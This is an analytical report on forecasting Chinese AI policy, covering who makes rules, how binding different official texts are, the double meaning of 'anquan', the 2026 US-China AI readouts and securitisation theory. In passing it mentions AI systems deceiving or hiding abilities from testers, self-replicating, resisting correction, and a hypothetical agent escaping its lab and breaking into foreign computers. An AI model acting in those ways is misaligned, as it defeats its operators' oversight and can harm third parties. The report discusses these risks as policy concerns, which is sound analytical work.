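# Forecasting Chinese AI policy: official safety statements, state control and national security use

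## Who makes AI policy in China, and what a forecaster wants to know

Three connected hierarchies make China's artificial intelligence policy: the Chinese Communist Party, the government under it, and the armed forces, which answer to the Party, not the government. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. Since then these bodies have issued many plans, standards and regulations, sometimes favouring growth and sometimes control. Chinese leaders say AI must stay under human control. They also command police forces, intelligence services and an army that have a good deal to gain from using it.

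The two positions do not conflict as long as safety rules apply only to companies, but they do when a rule would deprive the state of something it wants. Suppose a police bureau has an AI system that finds suspects faster than any officer, and its engineers cannot show that they could correct the system if it went wrong. A forecaster wants to know whether Chinese rules will limit the state's own use of AI when safety and national security use conflict in this way.

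A rule counts as a yes only if it is self-binding, meaning that it limits the state's own agencies and not only companies, and if it makes one of those agencies drop, delay or change a use of AI that it wanted. Strict rules for chatbot companies do not count, and some rules about government AI do not either. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. The 23 AI entries cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). One proposed ban covers the core technologies of AI agents that serve national defence and core government affairs, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*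 (2026). That ban would stop the export of these technologies but leave the army and the ministries as free to use them as before.

The event being forecast could also happen without becoming public. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023, China Daily's English version) requires the State Council to publish its regulations in an official gazette, but the army does not publish many of its internal rules. The absence of a public record is therefore weaker evidence that nothing has happened in the military than in the civilian ministries.

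### Frontier AI, loss of control and open weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. Regulators single these models out because new abilities tend to appear in them first, often before anybody has good tests for those abilities. Some of the abilities are dangerous, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

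Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. In misuse, by contrast, the system does what a malicious person asks. Chinese technical bodies have written about loss of control for some time. In February 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, advised developers to watch for deceptiveness, self-replication and self-modification in their models. The committee set no concrete tests for these, as *AI Policy in China* points out (Ng, 2024). Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety.

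An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards, so a government that worries about misuse mostly has to act before release. Chinese companies release strong models this way to win goodwill abroad, to attract the attention of investors and recruits, and because a shortage of chips makes it hard to serve users while training the next model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that officials may soon sort such models into tiers with different rules.

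In late 2026 China is the leading source of open-weight models and the second power in AI overall. In July the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several composite benchmarks, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, though Chinese models generally trail American ones, according to *China* (2026) by the risk consultancy AKE Group. People far outside China build on China's open-weight models, and Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues expected in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that the spread of these models would change which countries depend on which others for AI. China's weak point is computing power. Its laboratories still want more high-end chips than they can get, but they have reorganised around the shortage and spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic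 chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Capacity is still growing quickly. A government spokesman said that national AI computing capacity at the end of June was 2.8 times its level a year earlier, according to now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

### Who decides, and who can bind whom

The Communist Party holds the highest authority. Xi Jinping leads it as general secretary, chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and is state president. Below him are the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the wider Politburo, and Party commissions that steer particular fields. The State Council, China's cabinet, does not set its agenda independently of these Party bodies. The Party's Central Committee approved the council's legislative plan for 2026, according to the newsletter Ctrl+AI+Reg (2026).

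No official below Xi is responsible for all of AI policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing and the fullest recent account of who does what, calls the system "fragmented by design". Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commissions for national security and for cyberspace. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and science. Two other vice premiers, He Lifeng and Zhang Guoqing, cover trade talks with the United States and the industrial base respectively. One official can therefore present an AI model to Xi as a threat while another presents the same model as a source of growth.

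| Body | Its part in AI policy | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership and commissions | Sets direction and settles disputes | Everyone, including the armed forces |
| National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee | Pass and interpret laws | In form, all state bodies and companies |
| State Council | Issues administrative regulations and national plans | Ministries, local governments, companies |
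| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, algorithms and public AI services | Companies that offer those services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and technical standards | Companies in its sectors |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Planning, investment, computing infrastructure | Companies and local governments, largely through approvals and money |
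| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research policy and funding | Mainly those it funds |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Speaks for China in AI talks | No other domestic agency |
| Ministry of Public Security (the police) | Network security, cybercrime | Companies that run networks |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state-security risks | Companies and citizens, in state-security cases |
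| Central Military Commission and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) | Military AI | The armed forces |

Chinese state bodies of equal rank cannot give one another binding orders, so they negotiate and sign policies jointly. The order of the signatures shows their relative influence. When regulators issued rules for generative AI in 2023, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, signed second, behind the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and ahead of five other agencies. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reads this as a sign of the NDRC's rising influence. The science ministry led AI policy until about 2020, when the CAC overtook it.

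If the CAC wanted to restrict how the police use AI, it would need the agreement of the police ministry or an order from above them both. Diplomats have even less power. They can state principles on safety in Geneva or New York, but the foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the NDRC, the CAC, the police or the PLA, as Asia Society observes.

Civilian regulators have the least influence over the military. The Central Military Commission draws up the armed forces' regulations, and the theatre commands and services can add rules of their own, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese leader Xi Jinping signs order for revision to the rules*. Article 77 of the Legislation Law allows the premier and the Commission's chair, Xi, to issue joint regulations on defence development, so a rule covering both civilian and military bodies is possible, and Xi would sign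 it. Technology passes between the two sides more easily than rules do. Since 2018 the Commission has run rapid response groups in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users, and no civilian regulator has authority over what those users do with them.

A limit on the police or the army can therefore come from the Party leadership, a law the leadership has allowed to pass, or the police or army themselves. The CAC, whose AI rules outsiders study most, cannot impose one alone.

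Whether the leaders would see the need for such a limit depends partly on who advises them. Asia Society finds no Chinese agency that both specialises in evaluating frontier AI and has the power to act on the results. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders launched in February 2025 and present as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, though several of its members do. Warnings from the CAC probably reach the leaders fastest, because Cai Qi sits above it. But the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, and an agency with that background may be quicker to notice a model that gives forbidden answers than one that resists correction.

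### Seven kinds of official text

Official statements on AI come in several forms, and the forms differ in who has to obey them. From weakest to strongest in binding force:

1. A speech. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. Nobody has a legal duty to act on such a remark, though ambitious officials will try to.
2. A diplomatic initiative. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 offers principles to other governments and binds no agency at home. Initiatives can harden. Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization in November 2025, 29 countries signed up as founding members in July 2026, and the NPC Standing Committee ratified the founding agreement on 6 November, as reported in People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Even so, an agreement to set up an organisation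 is a long way from a limit on anybody's use of AI.
3. A plan. The State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, on spreading AI through the economy, on 21 August 2025, a date that comes from SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The NDRC has since promised to deepen the programme in the five-year plan for 2026–30, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Ministries and local governments have to pursue a plan's goals, but they have wide latitude in how.
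4. A voluntary commitment. Around the start of 2025 sixteen Chinese companies announced AI safety commitments similar to those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul the year before. Only the signatories have anything to keep, and they face no legal penalty if they break it.
5. A technical standard. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the main example here, although it is guidance from a standards body more than a standard proper. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in its second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models; a third version was out by September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Developers may ignore such texts in principle. In practice the CAC exerts influence through TC260 without issuing new binding rules, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases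 Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues, and companies have largely followed a TC260 document in the safety self-assessments that regulators require of them.
6. A departmental measure. This is a rule that one or more ministries issue within their remit. Under the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, any firm that offers such a service to the Chinese public has to register it first and hand in a self-assessment that exceeds 100 pages. By the end of 2025 firms had registered 748 services, Lawfare reports.
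7. A law. The NPC or its Standing Committee passes it, the president promulgates it, and in form everyone must obey, state agencies included. The Cybersecurity Law has had an article on AI since its 2025 amendment.

Between the last two sits the administrative regulation, which only the State Council can make and which outranks anything a ministry issues.

How binding a document is doesn't determine how much it requires or how much political weight it carries. The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law has the highest rank on the list, but it commits the state only in general terms to supporting AI innovation and strengthening risk prevention, and it creates no new obligations for developers, as AI Safety in China concluded. The Party's Third Plenum of July 2024, one of the large meetings that set national strategy, called for a system to oversee AI safety. Its decision is not a law, but Ng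 counted it among the strongest public signs of concern among top leaders, partly because Xi and other leaders co-edited study materials that placed AI safety beside biological security and natural disasters.

China still has no general AI law. The legislature included the subject in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Official language on legislation has become firmer over the past year. In March 2026 the legislature planned only "further research", China Daily reported. By May the State Council planned to accelerate comprehensive legislation, according to the National Law Review's translation of its plan. On 3 November the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on a basic and comprehensive law, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according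 to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

Forecasters should get some warning of what an AI law would contain. Once a bill is on the Standing Committee's agenda, the default is to publish the draft for at least 30 days of comment, although the committee's leaders can decide otherwise. The scope clause will be the first one to read, because it will determine whether the law covers the police, the intelligence services and the army.

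## What Chinese officials mean by safety, security and human control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which is protection from accidents and harm, and security, which is protection from enemies and disorder. The word next to it usually shows which one a speaker means, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). "AI *anquan*" is ambiguous because an AI system can cause accidents and can also help an enemy. Officials can therefore discuss it at length without specifying which meaning they intend.

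The ordinary Chinese word anquan means both "safety" and "security", and translators are not consistent about which they use. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI had to be "secure and controllable", according to the English report by the state news agency, Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). In November he wanted to guard against AI's "safety risks", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). An English reader could think that he had changed the subject because the translations use different words.

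The word *anquan* means both safety and security, and its security sense is broad. China's National Security Law of 2015 makes political security the foundation of national security, and political security means above all that the Party stays in power. A ministry that promises to protect AI *anquan* may therefore mean preventing a model from deceiving its testers, or preventing a chatbot from talking about the Tiananmen killings.

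The standard official formula is *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控), or "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". "Reliable" has its ordinary engineering meaning, that a system does its job every time. "Controllable" was used in technology policy before it was applied to AI. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to buy more "secure and controllable" technology, and foreign suppliers took this as pressure to hand over source code or lose the business to Chinese competitors. Technology is controllable in that sense if no foreign company or government can switch it off or spy through it. By that standard, moving an AI model from American chips to Chinese ones makes it more controllable, even if nobody can correct the model's behaviour.

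### Who controls what

The formula leaves out who does the controlling. Elsewhere official texts fill the gap, and they fill it differently depending on the subject.

When Chinese leaders talk to foreigners about control of AI, they describe people in general controlling the machine. In Shenzhen in November, Xi said that China and the United States should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Engineers can test for this by checking whether the operators can see what the system is doing, correct it and stop it. Xi's statement does not limit what the operators use the system for.

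In domestic regulation, the state controls companies. Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The worry is that a company could reach millions of people without the state knowing how its product works.

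Article 4 of the same measures is about control over information and puts the Party's interests first. It requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values" and bans generating content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a model refuses every forbidden question but hides its abilities from its testers, the Party has control over information, but the developers don't have control over the model. An unregistered chatbot that will discuss anything is outside the Party's control over information, even if its owner can shut it down immediately.

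A police surveillance system can meet all three senses of human control. Officers can switch it off, the company that built it answers to the ministry, and it helps to suppress speech the Party does not want. So a Chinese official can sincerely support all three and still accept no limit on the police. The principle would restrain a state agency only if the agency wanted a system that its own staff could not reliably correct or stop.

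The Party's own documents sometimes keep these concerns apart. In the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, the call for a system to oversee AI safety is in the chapter on national security, in a passage on public safety. A separate line about managing generative AI is in the chapter on culture, beside instructions on news, propaganda and online opinion. The decision therefore treats these as at least two problems, although the same regulator, the CAC, has a part in both.

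### Which words stand near anquan

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines what officials mean by a word by counting the words that appear near it. It covers official AI texts of 2023–2025 from China, the European Union and the United States, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Software split the Chinese texts into words using a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms, and in all three sets it joined fixed expressions such as "high risk" into single units, or tokens. It then moved a 15-token window, roughly one complex clause of a policy document, along the text and recorded which terms appeared in the window together.

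Common words share windows by accident. To correct for this, Guo and Zhang used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of all windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The first part compares how often two terms appear in the same window with how often they would if they were distributed at random. The division scales the result from −1 (the terms never appear together) through 0 (they appear together as often as expected by chance) to 1 (they only appear together).

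| Texts | Word | Nearest terms (NPMI) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | safety | health (0.517), security (0.319), trustworthy AI (0.270) |
| US | safety | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342), risk mitigation (0.225) |
| China | anquan | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226), rights/interests (0.225) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the European, American and Chinese governments regulate different things under the same name. In their account, European officials treat AI as a product to certify, much like a medical device, while American officials treat it as a system to make more dependable. In China, they write, anquan is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order", and the state manages AI as part of the country's infrastructure. They call this difference "structural incommensurability" and think it makes international coordination very hard even when governments sincerely want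 it.

This broad conclusion rests on small counts. The Chinese scores are lower than the European one partly because anquan is so frequent in the Chinese texts that hardly any word can score high with it. "Rights/interests" appears in 75 windows, all of which also contain anquan, yet its score is only 0.225. The published counts imply about 6,200 Chinese windows, with anquan in 37% of them. On those figures, stability appears with anquan about 2.6 times as often as it would by chance. The ratio is about 3.4 for health with safety in the EU texts and 6.7 for robustness with safety in the US texts. The Chinese association is still the weakest of the three, but its gap with the European one is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

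The small number of mentions is a bigger problem. As the window slides, each mention of a word falls into up to 15 windows. Stability appears in 135 windows, which means around nine mentions in the whole Chinese corpus, and evaluation appears in 105, or around seven. If one of the nine mentions of stability had been far from anquan, stability's score would have dropped to about 0.20 and it would rank fourth. Robustness appears in only 15 windows in the American corpus, so the statement that American safety is about robustness seems to rest on a single mention. Only the European finding is based on a lot of text, with health in 975 windows, but much of that score probably comes from the drafters' habit of writing "health, safety and fundamental rights" as a set phrase.

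Evaluation ranks almost as high as stability, and grading (0.199) and filing (0.196) are not far behind. Evaluation, grading and filing are ordinary activities of a safety regulator, so one could argue that anquan in Chinese AI policy mostly means testing and registration, which is fairly close to the EU's conformity assessments. Guo and Zhang predicted that "society" would be close to anquan and count the prediction as confirmed, although the word comes fourteenth on their list.

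They also describe anquan as a bridge between technical terms, such as model and algorithm, and political ones, such as society and governance. Betweenness, a standard measure of bridging in network research, counts how many of the shortest routes between other words run through a given word. Anquan scores 0.051, against 0.286 for algorithm and 0.298 for research and development. It has more direct links than any other term in the Chinese network, but a word that means both "safety" and "security" would tend to have more links anyway. A fairer test would count guojia anquan (national security) separately from anquan in the sense of a safety test. European drafters, who have a separate word for each, still put "security" closer to "safety" than any other term except "health".

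Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts record how officials want governance to work and that practice may differ. For example, a regulator might write "stability" in the preamble but spend its budget on red-teaming, where testers attack a model to find its faults. It might also write about testing but spend the budget on censors. Guo and Zhang's data also end in 2025.

The study does support the more modest claim that Chinese AI documents discuss social stability and technical testing in the same passages, using the word "anquan" for both. A foreign government that takes "AI anquan" to mean the kind of work its own safety institute does is therefore assuming more than the text supports. The evidence is too limited to show that the two sides could not agree on what they are regulating.

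### What the leaders have said since 2018

Xi and the central government have returned to the subject for eight years. The main statements are these:

| Date | Occasion | On risk and control |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo study session | Assess and prevent AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, keep AI safe/secure, reliable and controllable |
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI should always remain under human control, and people should be able to review, monitor and trace it |
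| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session | AI brings unprecedented risks; speed up laws and ethical rules; build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, Shanghai | AI should be secure and controllable and always under human control; no "overstretching" of national security |
| 24 September 2026 | Talks at the White House | AI must stay under human control; China and the US can jointly prevent misuse and abuse |
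| 19 November 2026 | Meeting in Shenzhen | Coordinate against safety risks; AI must always remain under human control |

The wording has varied with the audience. In the published summaries of the two Politburo sessions, where Xi addressed the country's leaders, AI has to be "controllable". The phrase "human control" appears instead in the 2023 Initiative, which Xi announced to foreign governments at a Belt and Road forum, and on the three occasions in 2026, all with foreigners present. This difference does not make the phrase insincere, but a Chinese official looking for instructions would find more of them in the Politburo summaries, which do not specify who should control AI.

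National security and AI's risks already appeared in the same sentence at the 2018 session, so the link predates the recent rivalry over chips and models. In April 2025, Xi then named specific things for the state to build, including systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Governments use such systems for floods and epidemics, and outsiders can check whether China has set them up for AI. In the 2026 statements, officials repeat the principle and ask other countries to cooperate, but they name nothing as concrete for China to do at home.

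Xi raised human control in the second of four points in Shanghai, which was about risk awareness. Under the same point, Xi urged all sides to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and not to put one country's security above that of others. The first, third and fourth points were openness, including open-source AI; the diversity of civilisations, which AI should not erode; and a larger role for the United Nations, with help for poorer countries.

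Chinese officials usually use "overstretching" to describe American export controls on advanced chips, so in the same point Xi was asking both for controllable AI and for fewer American restrictions on China's access to the hardware. The point reads more strangely in Chinese than in English, because the same word, anquan, names both the quality AI must have and the concept others should stop stretching. In effect Xi objected to other governments' securitisation, the practice of presenting a matter as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures. Three months later China drafted its own AI export controls, so Beijing seems to object to restrictions aimed at China rather than to treating AI as a security matter as such.

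### The readouts of September and November 2026

A readout is a government's published summary of a diplomatic meeting. Each side writes its own, so points that appear in both readouts are usually more reliable than points that appear in only one.

The Chinese and US governments had been preparing AI talks for some months. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The readouts of that summit already differed in substance. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Liu finds that both governments claimed "stability" but meant different things by it, with the Americans presenting a set of deals and the Chinese a doctrine. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

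Economic officials handled the preparations for September. AI came up during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that the two teams, meeting in New York, discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up an emergency channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trade officials can set up such a channel, but they don't command either side's military or intelligence services, which might well be involved in an incident serious enough to use it.

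Xi's words in Washington are in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the agreed outcomes. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a fuller text from the State Council, which matches the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) almost word for word. The *Fact Sheet*'s passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

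| September 2026 | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Emergency channel | For AI incidents | For SI incidents |
| What to call the technology | China respects the American choice of term | Both countries will say "super intelligence" |
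| Misuse | The two sides can jointly prevent misuse and abuse | Nothing in the AI passage |
| Human control | AI must stay under human control | Nothing in the AI passage |

The agreement on a dialogue and a channel is solid, because both governments published it in nearly the same words. It is less clear that they agreed on vocabulary. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake to him, and the White House reported that Xi had accepted the term. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice and that the two sides could keep talking, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Chinese texts continued to say AI. The choice of term is trivial, but one side appears to have reported a polite non-answer as consent, and the same could happen with claims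 about weapons.

The White House's omission of human control is weak evidence about what was discussed, because it published a list of outcomes, which leaves out much of a conversation. The Chinese foreign ministry published a summary of what Xi had said. Together, the texts support the conclusion that human control was Xi's stated position in Washington, but they don't establish that it was a joint commitment.

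Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The double meaning of anquan has practical consequences here. If an American laboratory loses control of an AI agent and the agent breaks into Chinese computers, both governments would presumably call that an incident. If an American chatbot spreads a rumour that brings crowds onto the streets of a Chinese city, Chinese officials could well call that a failure of AI anquan, while the Americans would call it speech. A written definition of an incident would test Guo and Zhang's claim better than any word count, since it would show whether the two bureaucracies can agree on what counts as one when they have to.

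The presidents met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. For this meeting, we compare Xinhua's readout with what Trump and Bessent told others.

| November 2026 | Chinese readout | American remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI must always remain under human control | Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI |
| Military AI | Nothing | As above |
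| Rules for AI | More communication and coordination against safety risks | Trump rejected global regulation |

Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). A day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's readout includes Xi's general sentence on human control but doesn't mention armed forces. The section on military practice discusses what the reported agreement could mean for weapons.

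The readout does not mention the September channel either, or whether the dialogue had held its November round. It does mention cooperation against drugs and online fraud, and the two presidents' plan to draw up an action plan on "strategic stability". Readouts are short, so an omission is weak evidence, but Chinese officials evidently did not think the channel was among the day's main results.

In Shenzhen, the Chinese president sounded keener on AI safety than the American president did. But he was asking for coordination from a president who publicly opposed global rules, so he ran little risk of having to accept any.

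### Concern about frontier risks, or Party goals in safety language

Specialists who read these statements disagree about what worries the people who write them.

Sheehan and Singer, and the analysts at Concordia AI, see growing concern about the risks of frontier AI itself. Their best evidence is TC260's warnings about loss of control and self-replication, rather than leaders' speeches. A government concerned only with censoring chatbots would have no reason to ask whether a model can copy itself to another server. Xi's call in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems also supports their view.

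The China Media Project, a research group that studies the Party's political language, is more sceptical. It interprets the vocabulary of safety as expressing older Party goals, especially the "guidance" of public opinion. In its view, a safe model is primarily one that gives politically acceptable answers. Article 4 of the Interim Measures lends support to this interpretation because it begins with socialist values.

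The TC260 text of February 2024 supports both camps. It warns of deception and self-replication, and also lists 31 risks for companies to screen for, starting with violations of the core socialist values. Companies had to test for these content risks with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and reach set pass rates, but the text set no tests for deception or self-replication. At that date Chinese officials had noticed the danger of uncontrollable AI but had built working procedures only for unacceptable speech. The difference is partly technical, because in 2024 nobody had a good test for self-replication, while any censor could write a list of forbidden questions. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of officials' priorities than it would be today, when evaluators in several countries have such tests.

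The two readings partly describe different people. Engineers on a standards committee can worry about models that resist correction while their superiors in the propaganda system worry about models that answer freely. Both can sign the same document because the word anquan covers both concerns. A forecaster therefore learns more from which group gets the staff, the money and the power to stop a release than from whether officials are sincere.

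Neither camp pays much attention to how Chinese officials might use safety language tactically. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. He argued that this would need cooperation with China, but also that China must not become the dominant AI power. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Within weeks Xi told Trump in Washington that AI must stay under human control. The dismissal and Xi's statement are consistent with a government that takes the risks seriously and suspects its rival of exploiting them. They are also consistent with a government that supports safety talk when it brings international influence, but objects when it would slow Chinese companies down.

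## What separates a safety-oriented state from a securitising one

A government that calls AI dangerous may be about to restrain its own use of the technology or to claim more freedom in using it. Securitisation theory explains how governments gain that freedom. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998) sets out the theory and treats security as a type of politics that people can apply to almost any subject, not only military ones.

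In securitisation, a speaker, usually a leader or a ministry, says that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the nation. The speaker asks for an exceptional measure, one that the ordinary rules would forbid, and an audience accepts or refuses. Suppose a president says that a rival's military AI endangers the nation and asks the legislature to exempt the army from a law on AI testing. This is an attempt to securitise military AI, and it succeeds only if the legislature agrees. The theory does not establish whether the rival's AI is as dangerous as the president says.

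Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016), use the term "enabling audience" for the audience whose consent empowers somebody to act. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair did not win over British public opinion, but Parliament's agreement was enough for him to go ahead.

### Where no audience can refuse

Securitisation theory grew out of European politics, and critics doubt that it works where leaders can rule by force. It is unclear what would make a measure exceptional if there is no democratic process to suspend.

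Vuori (2011), in *How to Do Security with Words*, a study of Chinese political campaigns from the Cultural Revolution to the suppression of Falun Gong, argues that every regime has its own rules, and that leaders who break them need a reason that satisfies at least the people who carry out their orders. In 1989 the Chinese leadership declared martial law in parts of Beijing, although the Party could have used force without it. Vuori suggests that governments seem to prefer having a legal justification. Governments can also fail to persuade, as when East Germany's ruling party called the demonstrators of 1989 counter-revolutionaries, but too few people believed it and the party lost power.

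*Securitizing the Muslim Brotherhood, Legitimizing State Violence and Renewing Authoritarianism* (Pratt and Rezk, 2018) describes such rules in Egypt. For decades Egyptians gave up political freedoms in return for welfare, secure jobs and subsidised goods, and the state reserved most of its violence for political opponents. After the army removed President Mohammed Morsi in July 2013, General Abdel Fatah El-Sisi asked Egyptians for "a mandate to fight terrorism", and three days later crowds came out in support. On 14 August security forces killed more than 800 civilians with little domestic outcry. The state then extended this exceptional level of repression to youth activists, trade unionists and other critics, until it became routine.

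In Chinese AI policy, the audience is mostly made up of groups the government needs to mobilise. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. None of them can vote the policy down, but they can comply slowly or only on paper. For police and military AI, the enabling audience is probably much smaller, perhaps a few members of the Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission, and nobody publishes their arguments. A forecaster will therefore rarely see when an audience accepts that AI is a security matter.

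Security language is not a reliable sign of an exceptional measure either. Vuori finds that people use it to get an issue onto the agenda, justify future acts, deter opponents, make a population obey and justify what they have already done. It can also be used to restrain a state. In 1947 a committee of atomic scientists led by Albert Einstein warned that another war would destroy civilisation and urged international control of atomic energy, under which the United States would have had to give up part of its sovereignty. A government can also securitise something without saying anything about it in public. Vuori quotes Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, who counted secret American programmes that never appear in the budget as a very clear case of security logic.

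A definition based on speeches would therefore misclassify many states. A more reliable definition would be based on what a state protects and which of its own activities it exempts from the rules.

The definition also has to cover regime survival, since Chinese law puts the Party's hold on power at the foundation of national security. *Towards a global security studies* (Nyman, 2023) analyses 140 Chinese texts from 1926 to 2022 and finds that this focus on the party-state has lasted, and that officials do not look mainly abroad for threats.

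### Two definitions and four combinations

A safety-oriented state accepts limits, including on its own agencies, to reduce harm from AI systems. It gives up things it would have liked to keep, such as an early product launch, a police tool or money that could have bought chips.

A securitising state both treats AI as a matter of national or regime survival and exempts its own security uses from limits. A government that talks constantly about survival but puts its army under the same testing rules as everyone else does not qualify, nor does one whose AI law omits the army by accident.

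A state can be both safety-oriented and securitising. It can spend heavily on preventing harm from commercial AI while leaving its intelligence services unrestricted. A state is more safety-oriented the more it gives up for safety, and more securitising the more security use it exempts from limits. A limit that makes the police or army give up something valuable therefore makes a state more safety-oriented and less securitising, but a state can still change a lot in one respect without changing in the other.

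| State | Companies | Civilian agencies | Police, intelligence services and army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-oriented only | Costly safety limits | Costly safety limits | Costly safety limits |
| Both | Costly safety limits | Costly safety limits | Exempt, in the name of survival |
| Securitising only | Rules that serve control, secrecy or rivalry | Few safety limits | Exempt, in the name of survival |
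| Neither | Few rules | Few safety limits | No special exemption, and little to be exempt from |

A state that is both safety-oriented and securitising is easy to misread, because observers will find good evidence of caution if they study its company rules and of recklessness if they study its army. A state that is neither can still be dangerous, since it may let a company release a harmful model through neglect.

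The way officials talk hints at where a state stands. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes threat language, which names an enemy and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, from risk language, which describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions and safety margins. Xi's April 2025 call for monitoring and early warning systems is risk language by this definition. But a government can use risk language about chatbots and threat language about chips at the same time.

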